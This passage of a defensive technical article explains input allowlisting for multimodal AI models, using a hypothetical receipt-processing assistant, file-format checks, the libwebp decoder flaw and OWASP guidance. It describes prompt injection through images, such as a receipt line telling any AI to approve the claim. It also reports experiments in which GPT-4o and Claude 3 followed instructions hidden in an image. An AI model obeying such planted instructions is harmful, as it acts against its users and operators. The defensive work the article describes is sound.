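# Input allowlisting as a defence for multimodal AI models

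## Allowlists, denylists and how a multimodal model takes in a file

An allowlist is a list of what a system permits, and the system refuses everything else. Security engineers have long applied this rule to network traffic, programs and text typed into web forms. It also serves as a defence for multimodal models, which are AI models that take in more than one kind of input, such as text, images and audio. Many of these are vision-language models, which take in both images and text. Anyone who can send such a model a picture, a voice note or a PDF can try to use that file to steer it, so the model's operator has good reason to consider which files should reach it. The protection an allowlist gives depends on what the list describes and on what happens to a file before it reaches the model.

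### The rule and its opposite

A denylist, by contrast, lists what a system forbids, and the system admits everything else. Older texts call allowlists "whitelists" and denylists "blacklists". A positive security model is a design that defines permitted input and refuses the rest by default. The term has an entry, *Positive security model*, in the archived wiki of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security.

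Firewalls are the most familiar case. A packet-filtering firewall checks each packet's addresses and port number against a table of rules. Vercara's *Understanding Positives and Negatives of a Web Application Security Model* (2021) compares the positive model to a firewall in which one rule denies everything and the administrator adds others to allow particular traffic. A company that only runs a public website can open the port for encrypted web traffic and leave the others shut, without knowing of any particular attack on the services behind the closed ports.

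Application control applies the same idea to software. The operating system runs a program only if its publisher's signature, its location or its hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file's bytes) is on a list. Traditional antivirus software works as a denylist, looking for the signatures of known malware.

In web input validation, the developer specifies what acceptable input looks like instead of trying to recognise bad input, so even attacks that nobody anticipated fail. Packt's *Leveraging the positive security model*, a section of a book on API security, treats the specification as a contract and anything outside it as invalid. Its example of the negative approach is ModSecurity, a web application firewall whose rules list malicious patterns and block requests that contain them. Packt considers this approach fragile, and OWASP explains that the developer ends up maintaining a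 long list of signatures and can never be sure that it covers everything.

An allowlist stops an unforeseen attack only if the attack lies outside what the list permits. A web form that accepts one of about 250 two-letter country codes meets this condition easily, because a country code leaves no room for anything else. The condition is harder to meet for a photograph, and tracing how a model takes one in helps show why.

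### From a photograph to a sequence of vectors

A hypothetical assistant processes expense receipts. An employee photographs a restaurant bill, and the assistant reads the merchant, date and total, then sends a claim to the accounts department. Its operator wants it to accept only pictures of receipts.

The phone sends a string of bytes in a container, the file format that packages the picture. The opening bytes identify the format. A PNG file, for instance, begins with a fixed eight-byte signature. The file name and the media type that the sender declares are only labels, and anyone can change them without altering the file's contents. Besides the compressed picture, the container may hold the camera model, the time and place of the photograph, the picture's orientation, a colour profile and a thumbnail.

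A decoder, usually a software library that many other products also use, decompresses the file into a grid of pixels. A 4,000 by 3,000 pixel photograph becomes 12 million pixels with three colour values each, or 36 million numbers.

Few models take in that many numbers. Preprocessing is the resizing, resampling and colour conversion that software applies to a decoded file before the model receives it. Suppose it shrinks the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels, a size that some open vision-language models have used. The result holds 338,688 numbers, less than one per cent of what the decoder produced. The small print on a long bill would be illegible at that size, so models meant for documents work at higher resolutions or cut the picture into tiles. In either case, the pixels that reach the model differ from the ones on the employee's screen.

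An encoder, which is a neural network, then turns the pixels into embeddings, lists of numbers (vectors) that represent what is in the picture. A common design cuts the square into 576 patches (24 rows of 24), each 14 by 14 pixels, and the encoder produces one vector for each patch. A further layer converts these vectors to the form that the language model uses for text tokens, the word fragments into which it divides written input. Schneider's *Multimodal prompt injection* describes vision-language models as merging the visual embeddings with the text tokens. The chip maker NVIDIA likewise describes models that integrate the different kinds of input directly.

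The model therefore works on one sequence containing the operator's instructions, the employee's question and the 576 vectors from the photograph. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to OWASP, told a trade conference that no reliable mechanism enforces privilege boundaries within such a sequence, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). Databases have had such a mechanism for years, the parameterised query, which lets a programmer send a query and its values separately so that the database never mistakes a value for a command.

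The merging also undermines many existing filters. A filter that scans strings for suspicious wording can't check the words in a photograph unless another program has first extracted them as text.

Sound is processed in a similar way. Software decodes the file into samples (measurements of the sound wave, thousands per second) and resamples them to the rate the model expects. An encoder then turns the result into vectors. Some systems transcribe speech first and pass on only the transcript. Many audio models, as Schneider points out, use acoustic representations instead of explicit text, so tone and background noise reach the model along with the words. For video, the system passes on selected frames as well as the soundtrack.

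A PDF is like a small program for drawing pages, and it can contain text, fonts, images, annotations, attachments and scripts. Some applications extract the text, some render each page as an image, and some do both. The extracted text can differ from the rendered page, since a PDF may contain text that a person reading the page would not see.

### Four ways to attack through a file

Attacks on the decoding software happen before the model receives anything. A malformed file triggers a bug in the decoder, typically a write past the end of a block of memory, which lets the attacker crash the service or run code on it. The same file would also endanger a photo-sharing site that uses no AI.

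Prompt injection does not require a malformed file. Someone places instructions in material the model has to process, and the model follows them against the intent of the user or the developer. For example, a receipt could have a line printed below the total instructing any AI system to approve the claim. The employee who photographs the receipt may be innocent and may not even have read it.

An adversarial perturbation is a small computed change to an image or sound that alters the model's output, and it need not contain words. Researchers at MIT 3D-printed a toy turtle whose surface pattern made an image classifier label it a rifle, and they computed the pattern to work from different viewpoints. Perturbations can therefore be on physical objects as well as in files, which matters for an assistant that only takes photographs of paper. An attacker might use one to make the assistant misread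 a total, or to steer its behaviour more generally.

The remaining threat comes from the user, with no third party involved. If the model refuses a typed request for output that the developer has forbidden, the user can put the request into a picture or speak it instead. The file may be exactly what it appears to be. Companies have done much of the training that teaches models to refuse harmful requests on text, and the refusal may not carry over to images or speech. This is a minor worry for the receipt assistant but a large one for a public chatbot that accepts any image.

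OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its Top 10 for applications built on large language models (LLMs) on 3 August 2026, and prompt injection (LLM01:2026) is again the first entry. According to a summary by Respan (2026), which sells tools for testing AI agents by attacking them, the entry defines a prompt injection as input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. The input can be text, an image, audio or video, and need not be readable or visible to a human. An injection is direct if it comes from the user, or from someone with the user's access, and indirect if the model picks it up from an outside source. Jailbreaking, the attempt to make a model violate its safety rules, counts as a kind of direct injection.

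That definition covers the user's forbidden request and, on a natural reading, the perturbation too. The narrower sense is more useful for judging a defence because the threats need different remedies. Rebuilding a file from its pixels may remove a decoder exploit, but it would leave an instruction printed in the image legible.

OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* described instructions hidden in images that accompany harmless text, and called defences specific to multimodal models an important area for further research. According to Respan, the 2026 entry added attacks that hide instructions in an image or an audio file. The 2025 text said it was "unclear if there are fool-proof methods of prevention", but the new guidance opens by stating that no reliable prevention exists today, according to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* (2026).

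It is harder to say how often such attacks succeed in practice. For the new edition of its ranking, OWASP collected 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The incidents made up a quarter of the ranking's weight, and a vote among practitioners made up the rest. On incident counts alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten, but the vote kept it in first place. OWASP's explanation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), is that teams work hard to stop it, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if the attacks were rare. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) calls hidden instructions in images and sound a "mostly undefended" route, but Invicti is a security vendor and gives no measurement to support this.

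OWASP's main advice is to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model may do and where its output may go. An input allowlist instead reduces what reaches the model, and the limits on action are still needed for whatever gets through.

### What a gate has to get right

Call the software that applies the list the gate, and let X be the set of all inputs that anyone could send. Within X, let A be the inputs the gate admits, B the legitimate ones and M the malicious ones. Security needs A and M to be disjoint, and usefulness needs B to lie inside A:

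A ∩ M = ∅ and B ⊆ A

Either condition is trivial to meet by itself, since a gate can be secure by refusing everything or useful by admitting everything. A legitimate input that falls outside A, such as a crumpled receipt that the gate misclassifies, is a false rejection.

A denylist D admits everything outside D, so A = X \ D, and security requires D to contain all of M. In principle, the two kinds of list are interchangeable, since permitting only A is the same as forbidding everything except A, but they treat unanticipated inputs differently. An allowlist rejects such an input, which at worst leads to a complaint about a false rejection, while a denylist admits it, and if it is malicious, there may be no complaint to reveal the mistake.

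The two conditions also imply that B and M cannot overlap, because an input in both would have to be both inside and outside A. Indirect injection makes this requirement hard to meet. The bill with the printed instruction supports an honest claim but also carries an attack. If the operator counts it in B, the gate must admit the attack, and if the operator counts it only in M, the gate must refuse the bill and an honest employee goes unpaid. A gate that can only accept or refuse whole files cannot resolve this, so some other part of the system must alter the file or restrict what passes on from it.

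X is also very large. Each of the 338,688 numbers in the shrunken photograph can take 256 values, so the number of possible pictures at that size alone has more than 800,000 digits. An operator can list the allowed pictures one by one only if the legitimate files are few and known in advance. Otherwise the operator has to write rules, and A is everything that satisfies them. An operator can write such rules at five levels.

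| Level | What the gate compares with the list | What the comparison rests on |
|---|---|---|
| File format | Type of file, its structure, the parts it contains | Parsing the bytes |
| Decoded signal | Dimensions, colour mode, duration, sample rate | Measurement after decoding |
| Content | What the picture shows or the recording says | An estimate by a classifier or text reader |
| Source | The exact file, its signer, or the account or device that sent it | A hash, a digital signature or a login |
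| Extracted value | A date, an amount or a choice read out of the file | Comparison with a range or a menu |

At the content level, the gate has to estimate whether the input is allowed, and an attacker can try to manipulate that estimate. The other comparisons can be exact, but incorrect values can still pass them. For example, a total can be wrong even if it falls within the permitted range.

The value of a list at any of these levels depends on completeness and on whether the gate checks the same picture that the model will receive. To be complete, the list has to include the legitimate inputs, and the gate has to cover every route to the model, including email attachments, links that the assistant fetches and images inside PDFs.

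The other problem is how much attacker-chosen content a permitted input can still carry. A country code can carry only the choice of a country, but a valid JPEG can carry nearly anything because a format rule doesn't limit what the picture shows. Even if the receipt assistant passes on only a sum of money, an attacker who controls the receipt can still choose the sum.

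## Drawing up the list and covering every way in

An operator can draw up an allowlist by working out what the task requires or by recording what people already send. Administrators face the same choice when they decide which programs a computer may run. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes both methods. An organisation can use software vendors' information about known good programs and add its own in-house ones, or it can scan a computer and list every program already on it.

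### Starting from the task

The receipt assistant needs only one still image for each claim, so the operator can leave audio and video off the list. Employees submit claims through the company's phone app, so nothing needs to arrive by email. Each entry has a reason, and the operator can delete the entry when that reason no longer applies.

A list written this way is limited by the operator's knowledge of the work. Someone who pictures a paper bill on a restaurant table may forget that airlines issue receipts as PDFs, that a taxi app may show its receipt only on a screen, and that many iPhones save photographs in a format called HEIC. *Pragmatic WAF Management*, Securosis' guide to web application firewalls, recommends observing traffic because administrators' beliefs about an application can differ from what it actually does. According to the guide, there is no other effective way to learn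 what normal behaviour is across all the applications on a network. That is plausible for a company with hundreds of old web applications, but probably too strong for an assistant with one narrow task.

### Starting from traffic

Many web application firewalls have a learning mode. F5's *Overview* describes one. The firewall logs requests that break its current policy and suggests changes, such as adding a file type, a web address or a form field that often appears. Each suggestion has a score, which reaches 100 per cent when the software has processed enough traffic to recommend accepting it. New entries go through a trial period, seven days by default, before the firewall enforces them. An administrator can approve suggestions by hand or let the software accept most of them when they reach 100 per cent.

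Learning misses whatever is rare. If a legitimate kind of file makes up a share p of submissions, and submissions are independent of one another, the chance that none appears among n recorded submissions is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose one receipt in 200 is a PDF from an airline. A trial with 200 receipts has a 37 per cent chance of containing none, and even with 600 receipts the chance is about 5 per cent. Submissions are also seasonal, so a trial in March is a poor guide to receipts from the December conference. Alert Logic, which sells a firewall of this type, warns customers that a policy is likely to cause false rejections if they put it into use before the software has fully verified it.

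The recorded traffic may also contain attacks. Robertson, Maggi and colleagues (2010) describe the ideal case, in which a system learns normal use automatically and switches to detecting attacks once it has enough data. But the system cannot independently verify that the traffic it learned from was harmless. Pałka and Zachara (2011), in *Learning Web Application Firewall*, warn that problems in classifying the training data can impair the firewall's later decisions. For lists of programs, Sedgewick and colleagues say an administrator should scan only a computer that no end user has ever touched, because scanning any other risks putting malware on the list.

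F5 advises administrators to consider accepting a suggestion when many requests from many different addresses support it. This is reasonable evidence of ordinary use, but an attacker who controls many addresses could produce the same pattern. F5's *Lab 2*, a training exercise, recommends developing the policy from trusted sources while the application is in testing. For the receipt assistant, that could mean a trial in which a few staff photograph bills they have read.

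Even clean traffic may include inputs the task doesn't need. If employees in the trial occasionally attach a holiday video by mistake, a learning system may treat video as normal. Learning also works best on properties with few possible values. F5 calls file types "low-hanging fruit", and a gate could learn typical image dimensions almost as easily. It can't learn a list of acceptable photographs, because almost every photograph is new.

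The two methods work better together. The operator drafts the list from the task, then runs the gate in what Sedgewick and colleagues call audit mode, where the software admits everything and logs what falls outside the list. NIST recommends this step because it reveals important omissions without disrupting work.

Suppose the receipt gate logs 2,000 submissions in a month, and 140 of them break a draft rule that permits only ordinary JPEG and PNG pictures. Sixty are HEIC photographs, 45 are PDF invoices, 25 are screenshots with a transparency layer and 10 are videos sent by accident. The app can convert the HEIC files to JPEG and remove the transparency before sending them. PDF invoices can go to a person in the accounts department, and the gate can still refuse videos. The operator has learned from the log that the draft rule would have refused 130 legitimate submissions, and can handle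 all of them without adding a format to the list. Audit mode offers no protection, so staff should approve claims by hand during that month.

### A policy for the receipt assistant

The finished policy could look like this. The numbers are illustrative, and a different company would choose others.

| Property | What the gate permits | What happens to anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Format | JPEG or PNG, judged from the file's structure | Refused |
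| Dimensions | 600 to 6,000 pixels on each side, and no more than 24 million pixels in total | Refused, with a request to take the picture again |
| Colour channels | Red, green and blue, with 8 bits each | Refused |
| Frames | One | Refused |
| Metadata | Orientation, which the gate applies and then discards | Removed, and the picture continues |
| Source | An employee logged in to the company's expense app | Refused |
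| Fields returned | A date in the last 90 days, a total from 0.01 to 500.00, a currency from a fixed list and a merchant from the company's register | Sent to a person in accounts |

The pixel limit restricts how much memory a picture can occupy after decoding. At three bytes per pixel, 24 million pixels take up 72 megabytes, however small the compressed file was. The minimum dimensions keep out pictures too small to read.

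The rule about frames exists because some formats, such as the animated variant of PNG, can hold a sequence of pictures. A gate that inspected only the first frame could miss what the model receives in a later one. Transparency causes a similar problem, since the same file can look different on white and black backgrounds.

The gate removes metadata that is not on the list instead of refusing the file. Nearly every phone photograph contains a camera model and a time, so refusing these files would block almost every honest claim. Orientation is an exception because without it the picture might reach the model sideways.

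The operator wants a picture of a receipt, but no row requires one because such a rule would have to rely on a classifier's estimate. A photograph of a cat can therefore pass every rule about the file. The last row should still stop the claim, unless the model invents a plausible date and total.

### Exceptions and entries that permit too much

Leaving a legitimate input off the list is a safer mistake than allowing a harmful one. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder recommended basing access on permission instead of exclusion. They called this principle fail-safe defaults and credited it to a suggestion E. Glaser had made ten years earlier. One of their reasons was that people quickly notice when a system wrongly refuses access.

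A complaint reveals a false rejection, but it also creates pressure to relax the rule. At 5,000 receipts a month, a false rejection rate of 2 per cent means 100 refused claims and perhaps as many messages to the accounts department. Sedgewick and colleagues describe a similar problem with software updates. A patched program no longer matches its old hash, so the computer may refuse to run it, and organisations that install patches quickly are the most likely to have this problem. Many products therefore let an administrator name a trusted updater, whose files go on the list automatically. This keeps the computers working, but anyone who compromises the updater can add to the list.

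Sedgewick and colleagues recommend a waiver process for unusual cases. If a hotel will issue only PDF invoices, for example, the quickest fix is to add PDF to the permitted formats, but that would admit PDFs from everyone, along with the scripts and attachments they can contain. Under a narrower exception, staff would review that hotel's invoices by hand until a fixed date and record who approved the arrangement. This takes some staff time but leaves the list unchanged.

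An overly broad allowlist is a recognised software weakness. MITRE, a US nonprofit that maintains a public catalogue of such weaknesses, defines it in *CWE-183* as a list that lets in an unsafe input because its author assumed the input was safe. MITRE's examples include sandboxes (restricted environments for running untrusted code) whose allowlists contained unsafe functions, so an attacker could escape using only what the list permitted. The next entry, CWE-184, covers incomplete lists of disallowed inputs, the corresponding fault in denylists.

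An allowlist can be too permissive because an entry is dangerous in itself, as with the PDF exception, or because a rule matches more than its author intended. For example, a gate that accepts any media type beginning "image/" will accept SVG as well as photographs. SVG is a text-based drawing format that can contain scripts and references to outside files. Listing JPEG and PNG individually instead excludes SVG.

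Broad entries need less upkeep but permit more. A list of program hashes needs a new entry after every patch, whereas a list of trusted publishers rarely changes. However, Sedgewick and colleagues point out that trusting a publisher also permits older versions of its programs, including those with known vulnerabilities. The receipt operator faces the same tradeoff when choosing between a register of merchants, which somebody must maintain, and a free text field, which needs no maintenance but lets whoever printed the receipt write anything in it.

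### Covering every path to the model

An allowlist only works on files that are checked against it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation says that the system must check every access to every object. They were writing about programs that read stored information, but the principle also applies to files sent to a model. They extended it beyond normal operation to initialisation, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, which are easy to overlook. The receipt assistant might have a queue that resubmits failed claims, a page where engineers upload test pictures and a script that once imported last year's receipts. If any of these calls the model directly, its files bypass the allowlist.

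An omitted path is harder to discover than an omitted format, because employees won't complain that the assistant reads email attachments without checking them. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that normal use doesn't reveal unwanted access paths, since ordinary users don't try to exploit them, and concluded that someone has to inspect the design itself.

Some of these paths don't look like uploads. Yeo and Choi (2025), in *Multimodal Prompt Injection Attacks*, mention earlier work in which attackers placed instructions in a web page's metadata and in linked resources. They also cite a press report about a malicious calendar invite used to hijack Google's Gemini and take control of smart home devices. The table lists paths an operator might find in an assistant like this one, and a way to deal with each.

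| Path | Who can choose what arrives | Treatment in the receipt assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph sent through the app | The employee, and whoever printed the bill | Passes through the gate |
| File name | Whoever last named the file | Replaced with a number |
| Alternative text (a written description attached to an image) | The author of the page or document | Never forwarded |
| Email attachment | Anyone who knows the address | Email submission switched off |
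| Link that a tool fetches | The owner of the site, who can change the contents later | No tool for fetching links |
| File inside an archive such as a ZIP | Whoever packed the archive | Archives are not a permitted format |
| Screenshot taken by an AI agent | Anyone whose content is on the screen | No access to a screen |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose earlier input influenced what the assistant saved | No memory between claims |

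Most of these treatments remove a path instead of guarding it, which leaves the operator less to check. That is possible because the assistant has only one job. A general office assistant may need its email, links and memory, and each would need its own rules. Those rules can have weaknesses, as the domain lists used for links do.

Memory is particularly easy to miss because the text comes from inside the system. If the assistant saves a note about a merchant after reading a bill in March, and reads the note in April, words from the bill may return without passing any check. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that remember the result of an earlier check, since the authority behind it may have changed. A saved note can be worse, because the system may never have checked its contents.

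The operator can find the paths by starting at the model and working backwards. The software assembles a request for each claim, and a log of the complete request shows everything the model received. The operator divides the request into its parts (the instructions, the picture, the employee's question, any text from tools or memory) and traces each part through the code to where it entered the system. For every part, the inventory should record who could have chosen the contents and which check those contents passed. The inventory is unfinished until someone can explain where every part came from.

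The operator can help confirm the result by searching in the other direction, putting a different harmless marker word in each place an outsider could write, such as a file name, an image description or the subject line of an email, and then searching the logged requests for those words. A marker that turns up unexpectedly reveals a path to the model. A missing marker is weaker evidence that no path exists, because the system may use the path only under conditions that the test didn't create.

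OWASP's *Input threats*, part of its guidance on AI security, recommends logging much of what this inventory needs, including inputs, preprocessing steps, the arguments of tool calls, and the source and writer of each memory entry. OWASP intends the logs mainly for detecting and investigating incidents, but an operator can also use them to compare the paths in use with those in the inventory, which matters whenever a developer adds a feature.

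The system's design can help ensure that every request passes through the gate. If only the gate holds the credential for the model service, a forgotten script that tries to call the model directly will fail, and somebody will notice. The gate still has to check every part of each request, because a checked photograph could arrive with an unchecked file name or saved note.

### Testing the list

The operator should test the list on legitimate submissions that it didn't use to write the list. Submissions from the most recent weeks are better than a random sample, because new phones, merchants and receipt layouts keep appearing and the list will have to handle them. If the gate refuses 12 of 1,000 such receipts, the estimated false rejection rate is 1.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.1 per cent. The rate can be much higher for some groups, so the operator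 should also break down the refusals by phone model, country and type of merchant.

The other half of the test uses files just outside the policy. A developers' guide to permissive lists, also titled *CWE-183*, pairs inputs that a rule should accept with close variants that it should reject. For the receipt gate, a picture 6,000 pixels wide should pass and one 6,001 pixels wide should fail, if both satisfy every other rule. Other near misses include a picture with a second frame, one with a transparency layer, a PDF renamed as a JPEG and a total of 500.01.

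Each of these files should break only one rule, and the log should show that the gate refused it for that reason. Otherwise a faulty check can go unnoticed. If an animated picture is also too large, the gate will refuse it for its size even if the frame check never runs.

Sedgewick and colleagues recommend similar trials for program allowlists, in which testers install patches, alter permitted programs by hand and confirm that the controls are hard to bypass. MITRE also rates automated source code analysis as highly effective for finding permissive lists, although it notes that such tools find only some instances. A tool may detect a pattern that matches too much text, but it is unlikely to determine whether an expense system needs SVG files.

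Every test should run again after a change to the list, the app or the decoder. A receipt with hostile instructions printed on it would pass all the tests, since it meets every rule in the policy.

### Advice for multimodal systems

Published advice specific to multimodal models includes allowlists, but little evidence supports it. Yeo and Choi list defences for each stage of a model's processing. Where input enters the system, they include allowlists of domains and of MIME types (the media types that senders declare), alongside input sanitisation, labels recording where material came from, and preliminary filters. They present these as proposals from the literature and give no rules for building the lists.

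In their experiments, Yeo and Choi built a website resembling a Korean cultural heritage portal, hid instructions in its content and asked eight commercial models to summarise it. Of the two models that could take in images, GPT-4o followed the instructions placed in an image and Claude 3 partially followed them. Yeo and Choi describe the models as relying on their built-in safeguards alone, although the program that collected the text removed HTML comments and some common attack phrases. The experiments didn't test an allowlist.

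The results can't show how much either kind of list would have helped. Yeo and Choi also caution that they reconstructed some success rates from incomplete logs, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. The set-up suggests that a domain list that omitted the test site would have stopped the attack before any content reached the model, but that a MIME list that permitted web pages and common image formats would have let it through, because the attack needed no unusual file type.

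## Checking and rebuilding files

The receipt policy permits only JPEG and PNG. A gate can check a file's format in several ways, but the simplest prove very little. OWASP's *File Upload Cheat Sheet*, a guide for web developers, recommends combining several techniques because none is enough alone.

### The name, the label and the opening bytes

A file's extension, such as .jpg, is only a label. A filename can also have two extensions, and a poorly written check may use one while the program that later opens the file uses the other. OWASP advises developers to list the extensions they permit, with only one image type if that is enough, and calls blocking particular extensions "very dangerous".

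The declared media type is no better as evidence of what a file contains, but checking it catches honest mistakes. An employee who attaches a spreadsheet instead of a photograph can get a helpful message at once.

A file's opening bytes are better evidence of its format, since they are part of the file. But an attacker can put the eight-byte PNG signature in front of any data, so a correct signature doesn't prove that the rest of the file is a PNG. OWASP warns against relying on signature checks alone because bypassing them is common and easy.

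### Reading the file to the end

A full parse reads the whole file according to its format. A PNG file is a series of chunks, each with a length, a four-letter type, some data and a checksum. The parser checks that every length fits inside the file, that the checksums match and that the chunks are in a valid order. It can also apply an allowlist to the chunk types. An ordinary image needs only the header, the palette, the compressed picture and the end marker, so the gate can drop text chunks and refuse files with animation chunks. The checksums detect accidental damage, but they don't stop an attacker, who can compute correct ones.

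A file that parses successfully is well formed according to that parser. Another program may still interpret it differently, and its compressed data may still be dangerous to decompress.

The gate must apply its size limits before it decodes the whole picture. PNG's compression method can shrink very repetitive data about a thousandfold, so a 10-megabyte file could expand to roughly 10 gigabytes. OWASP therefore says size limits should account for the decompressed size. The receipt gate can read the width and height from the header, refuse anything above 24 million pixels, and stop the decoder if it produces more data than the header specifies.

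Some files are valid in two formats at once, such as a picture and a ZIP archive. This is possible because an image decoder starts at the first byte and stops at the end marker, while a program that opens ZIP archives looks for an index near the end of the file. In 2008 security researchers showed that a file could be both a GIF picture and a Java archive, so a website that accepted pictures could end up hosting a program. In an AI system, the gate might check the picture while a later document tool opens the archive. Refusing any bytes after the end marker catches an archive added there, but a second format can also sit inside a permitted part of the file, such as a comment.

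Compound formats hold other files. A Word document (DOCX) is a ZIP archive of text and pictures, and a video file can contain several soundtracks and sets of subtitles. Checking the outer file doesn't show what is inside, so the gate has to unpack it and apply the allowlist to each part, with a limit on how many layers it will open. OWASP recommends against accepting ZIP files because they can contain any other type of file.

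Smooks (2021), an open-source project for processing structured data, describes a filter for NITF, a format that national security systems use to package images with their metadata. The filter unpacks the file, checks that it is as expected and repacks it. If the check fails, the filter sets the data aside for a person to review.

### What the model providers accept

An operator's list of allowed formats can only include formats the provider accepts. Anthropic's *Vision* and OpenAI's image guide list nearly the same image formats, while Google's *Image understanding* leaves out GIF and adds the iPhone formats. Anthropic's *PDF support*, OpenAI's *File inputs* and Google's *Document understanding* describe how each service processes PDFs.

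| Provider | Still images | Documents sent through the programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | JPEG, PNG, GIF, WebP | PDF |
| OpenAI | JPEG, PNG, WebP, GIF without animation | PDF, word-processor files, slides, spreadsheets, plain text, code |
| Google | JPEG, PNG, WebP, HEIC, HEIF | PDF, with other types read as plain text |

OpenAI's very long list of accepted document types includes saved emails, calendar entries and shell scripts, none of which an expense assistant needs. A provider has to serve every customer, so an operator who copies its list loses most of the benefit of an allowlist.

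The provider can also extend its list of accepted formats at any time. An earlier version of Google's *Explore audio capabilities with the Gemini API* listed six audio formats: WAV, MP3, AIFF, AAC, OGG Vorbis and FLAC. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), which tracks changes to such pages, reports that the documentation added several more on 28 August 2026, including M4A, Opus and WebM. An operator who forwards whatever the service accepts could start admitting new formats without deciding to.

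Documentation can be wrong about supported formats, too. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *HEIC image supported or not (docs say yes, but they don't work)?*, a user reports that the service rejected HEIC pictures even though its documentation lists the format as supported. Converting them to JPEG first, as the receipt app does, avoids the problem.

The policy's limit of one frame matters because Anthropic uses only the first frame of an animation. A filter that sampled a later frame would approve a picture the model never receives. The gate has to count the frames itself, because an animated PNG begins with the same eight bytes as an ordinary one, and WebP files can also be animated.

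### The libwebp flaw

A file can follow every format rule and still exploit a flaw in the software that decodes it. Wiz's *CVE-2023-4863* records that Apple's security team and the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto discovered a flaw in libwebp, a widely used library for decoding WebP images, in September 2023. The title is the flaw's identifier in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to another database, GCVE (2023), Google warned that attackers had already exploited the flaw.

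The flaw was that the library could reserve too little memory. Lossless WebP files use Huffman codes, which represent common values with fewer bits than rare ones, and the library builds lookup tables to decode them quickly. According to *CVE-2023-5129*, a duplicate entry that the US National Vulnerability Database lists as withdrawn, the library took the size of the memory block from a precomputed array. Those sizes accounted only for first-level tables, which handle codes of up to 8 bits. But the library accepted codes of up to 15 bits, and codes longer than 8 bits need second-level tables. A specially made file could cause the library to write these tables past the end of the block.

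An attacker could use this flaw to crash a program or run code in it. Red Hat warns in *CVE-2023-4863* that it potentially affected servers that process images as well as desktop programs. Miggo, a security company, lists as affected versions before 10.0.1 of Pillow, the standard Python library for handling images. Miggo's *GHSA-jh2j-j4j9-crg3* adds a Python package of OpenCV, a computer vision library. Developers routinely use both libraries to prepare pictures for AI models.

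Such a file could have the correct extension, media type and signature, because it really was a WebP image. A gate that allowed WebP and rebuilt files with an old version of Pillow would itself have triggered the attack.

A gate that left WebP off its list would have been safe from this flaw only if it also controlled which decoder ran. Image libraries commonly identify the format from a file's opening bytes and choose a decoder automatically, so a WebP file called receipt.jpg would still reach libwebp if the gate checked only the name. Pillow lets the developer pass a list of formats to try when opening a file, and the receipt gate should set that list to JPEG and PNG. Decoders for those formats have also had flaws, but allowing only two formats gives an attacker fewer decoders to exploit.

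### Sandboxes and memory-safe decoders

The remaining decoders may still have flaws, so the gate should run them in a sandbox. Here, the sandbox is a separate process that can't open network connections, read passwords or write to the company's files, and that has fixed limits on memory and running time. It takes in the file and returns only pixels.

An attacker who takes over this process can make it return any picture, but this gains them little because the sender of a file already chooses the picture. If the same process later decodes other people's receipts, the attacker could read or change those too. Starting a fresh process for each file prevents this. The sandbox can also have a flaw, so a determined attacker might use one exploit to take over the decoder and another to escape the sandbox.

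A decoder written in a memory-safe language, such as Rust, addresses the cause of the libwebp flaw more directly. In ordinary Rust code, an attempt to write past the end of an array stops the program instead of overwriting other memory. An attacker might still crash the decoder, make it use too much memory or exploit a mistake in its logic.

A package's language doesn't reliably show whether it is memory-safe, however. GCVE's records include a Rust package called libwebp-sys2, and GitLab's *CVE-2023-4863* (2023) covers another called webp. Both were vulnerable because they called the original C library. An operator who wants a memory-safe decoder has to check which libraries the package calls. Even then, the sandbox is worth keeping because it also limits the damage from flaws that a memory-safe language doesn't prevent.

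### Why simple formats are safer

Researchers in language-theoretic security (LangSec) trace many such flaws to the design of the formats themselves. *The Science of Insecurity* (Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus, 2011) attributes a huge share of insecurity to protocols and formats that nobody can process securely without solving a provably unsolvable problem.

In this argument, the valid inputs to a program form a language in the mathematical sense, meaning a set of strings. A grammar defines which strings belong to the set, and the code that reads the input is a recogniser for it. A program should confirm that the whole input belongs to the language before acting on any part of it. Programs often mix the two steps, so they have already used some of the input by the time they detect that it is invalid.

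The difficulty of recognition depends on the grammar. Recognising a regular language, such as the set of two-letter codes, takes only a fixed amount of memory. A context-free language can include brackets nested to any depth, so the recogniser also needs a stack to keep track of them. If a format can contain arbitrary programs, and a file counts as safe only if its program never does a certain thing, no algorithm can classify every file correctly. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that the halting problem is unsolvable.

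Complex formats also make it harder to ensure that two programs interpret a file the same way. In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) formalise the parse tree differential attack, which exploits differences in how two components interpret the same message. Such an attack could target a gate and the decoder behind it. An algorithm can determine whether two regular grammars define exactly the same language, but no general algorithm can do this for context-free grammars. Testing may reveal disagreements between parsers of a complex format, but it can't prove that there are none.

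A plain grid of pixels is much simpler to check than a PDF with scripts. If the sandbox reports a picture 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high, with three bytes per pixel, exactly 36,000,000 bytes should follow. The checker only has to multiply these numbers and compare the result with the length of the data, because any sequence of bytes of that length is a valid picture.

This advice is hard to follow because employees have to submit the files their phones and suppliers produce. A complete recogniser for JPEG has to do most of what a decoder does, and it can have its own bugs. Everfox, which sells file-security products, says that a detailed PDF checker can mishandle unusual data, and that an attacker may exploit this to take control of the checker.

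The libwebp fix follows the order that LangSec recommends. It first checks that the data for the table are valid, then reserves more memory if the table needs it. Automotive Grade Linux, an open-source operating system for vehicles, includes the patch with a description.

### Rebuilding the file

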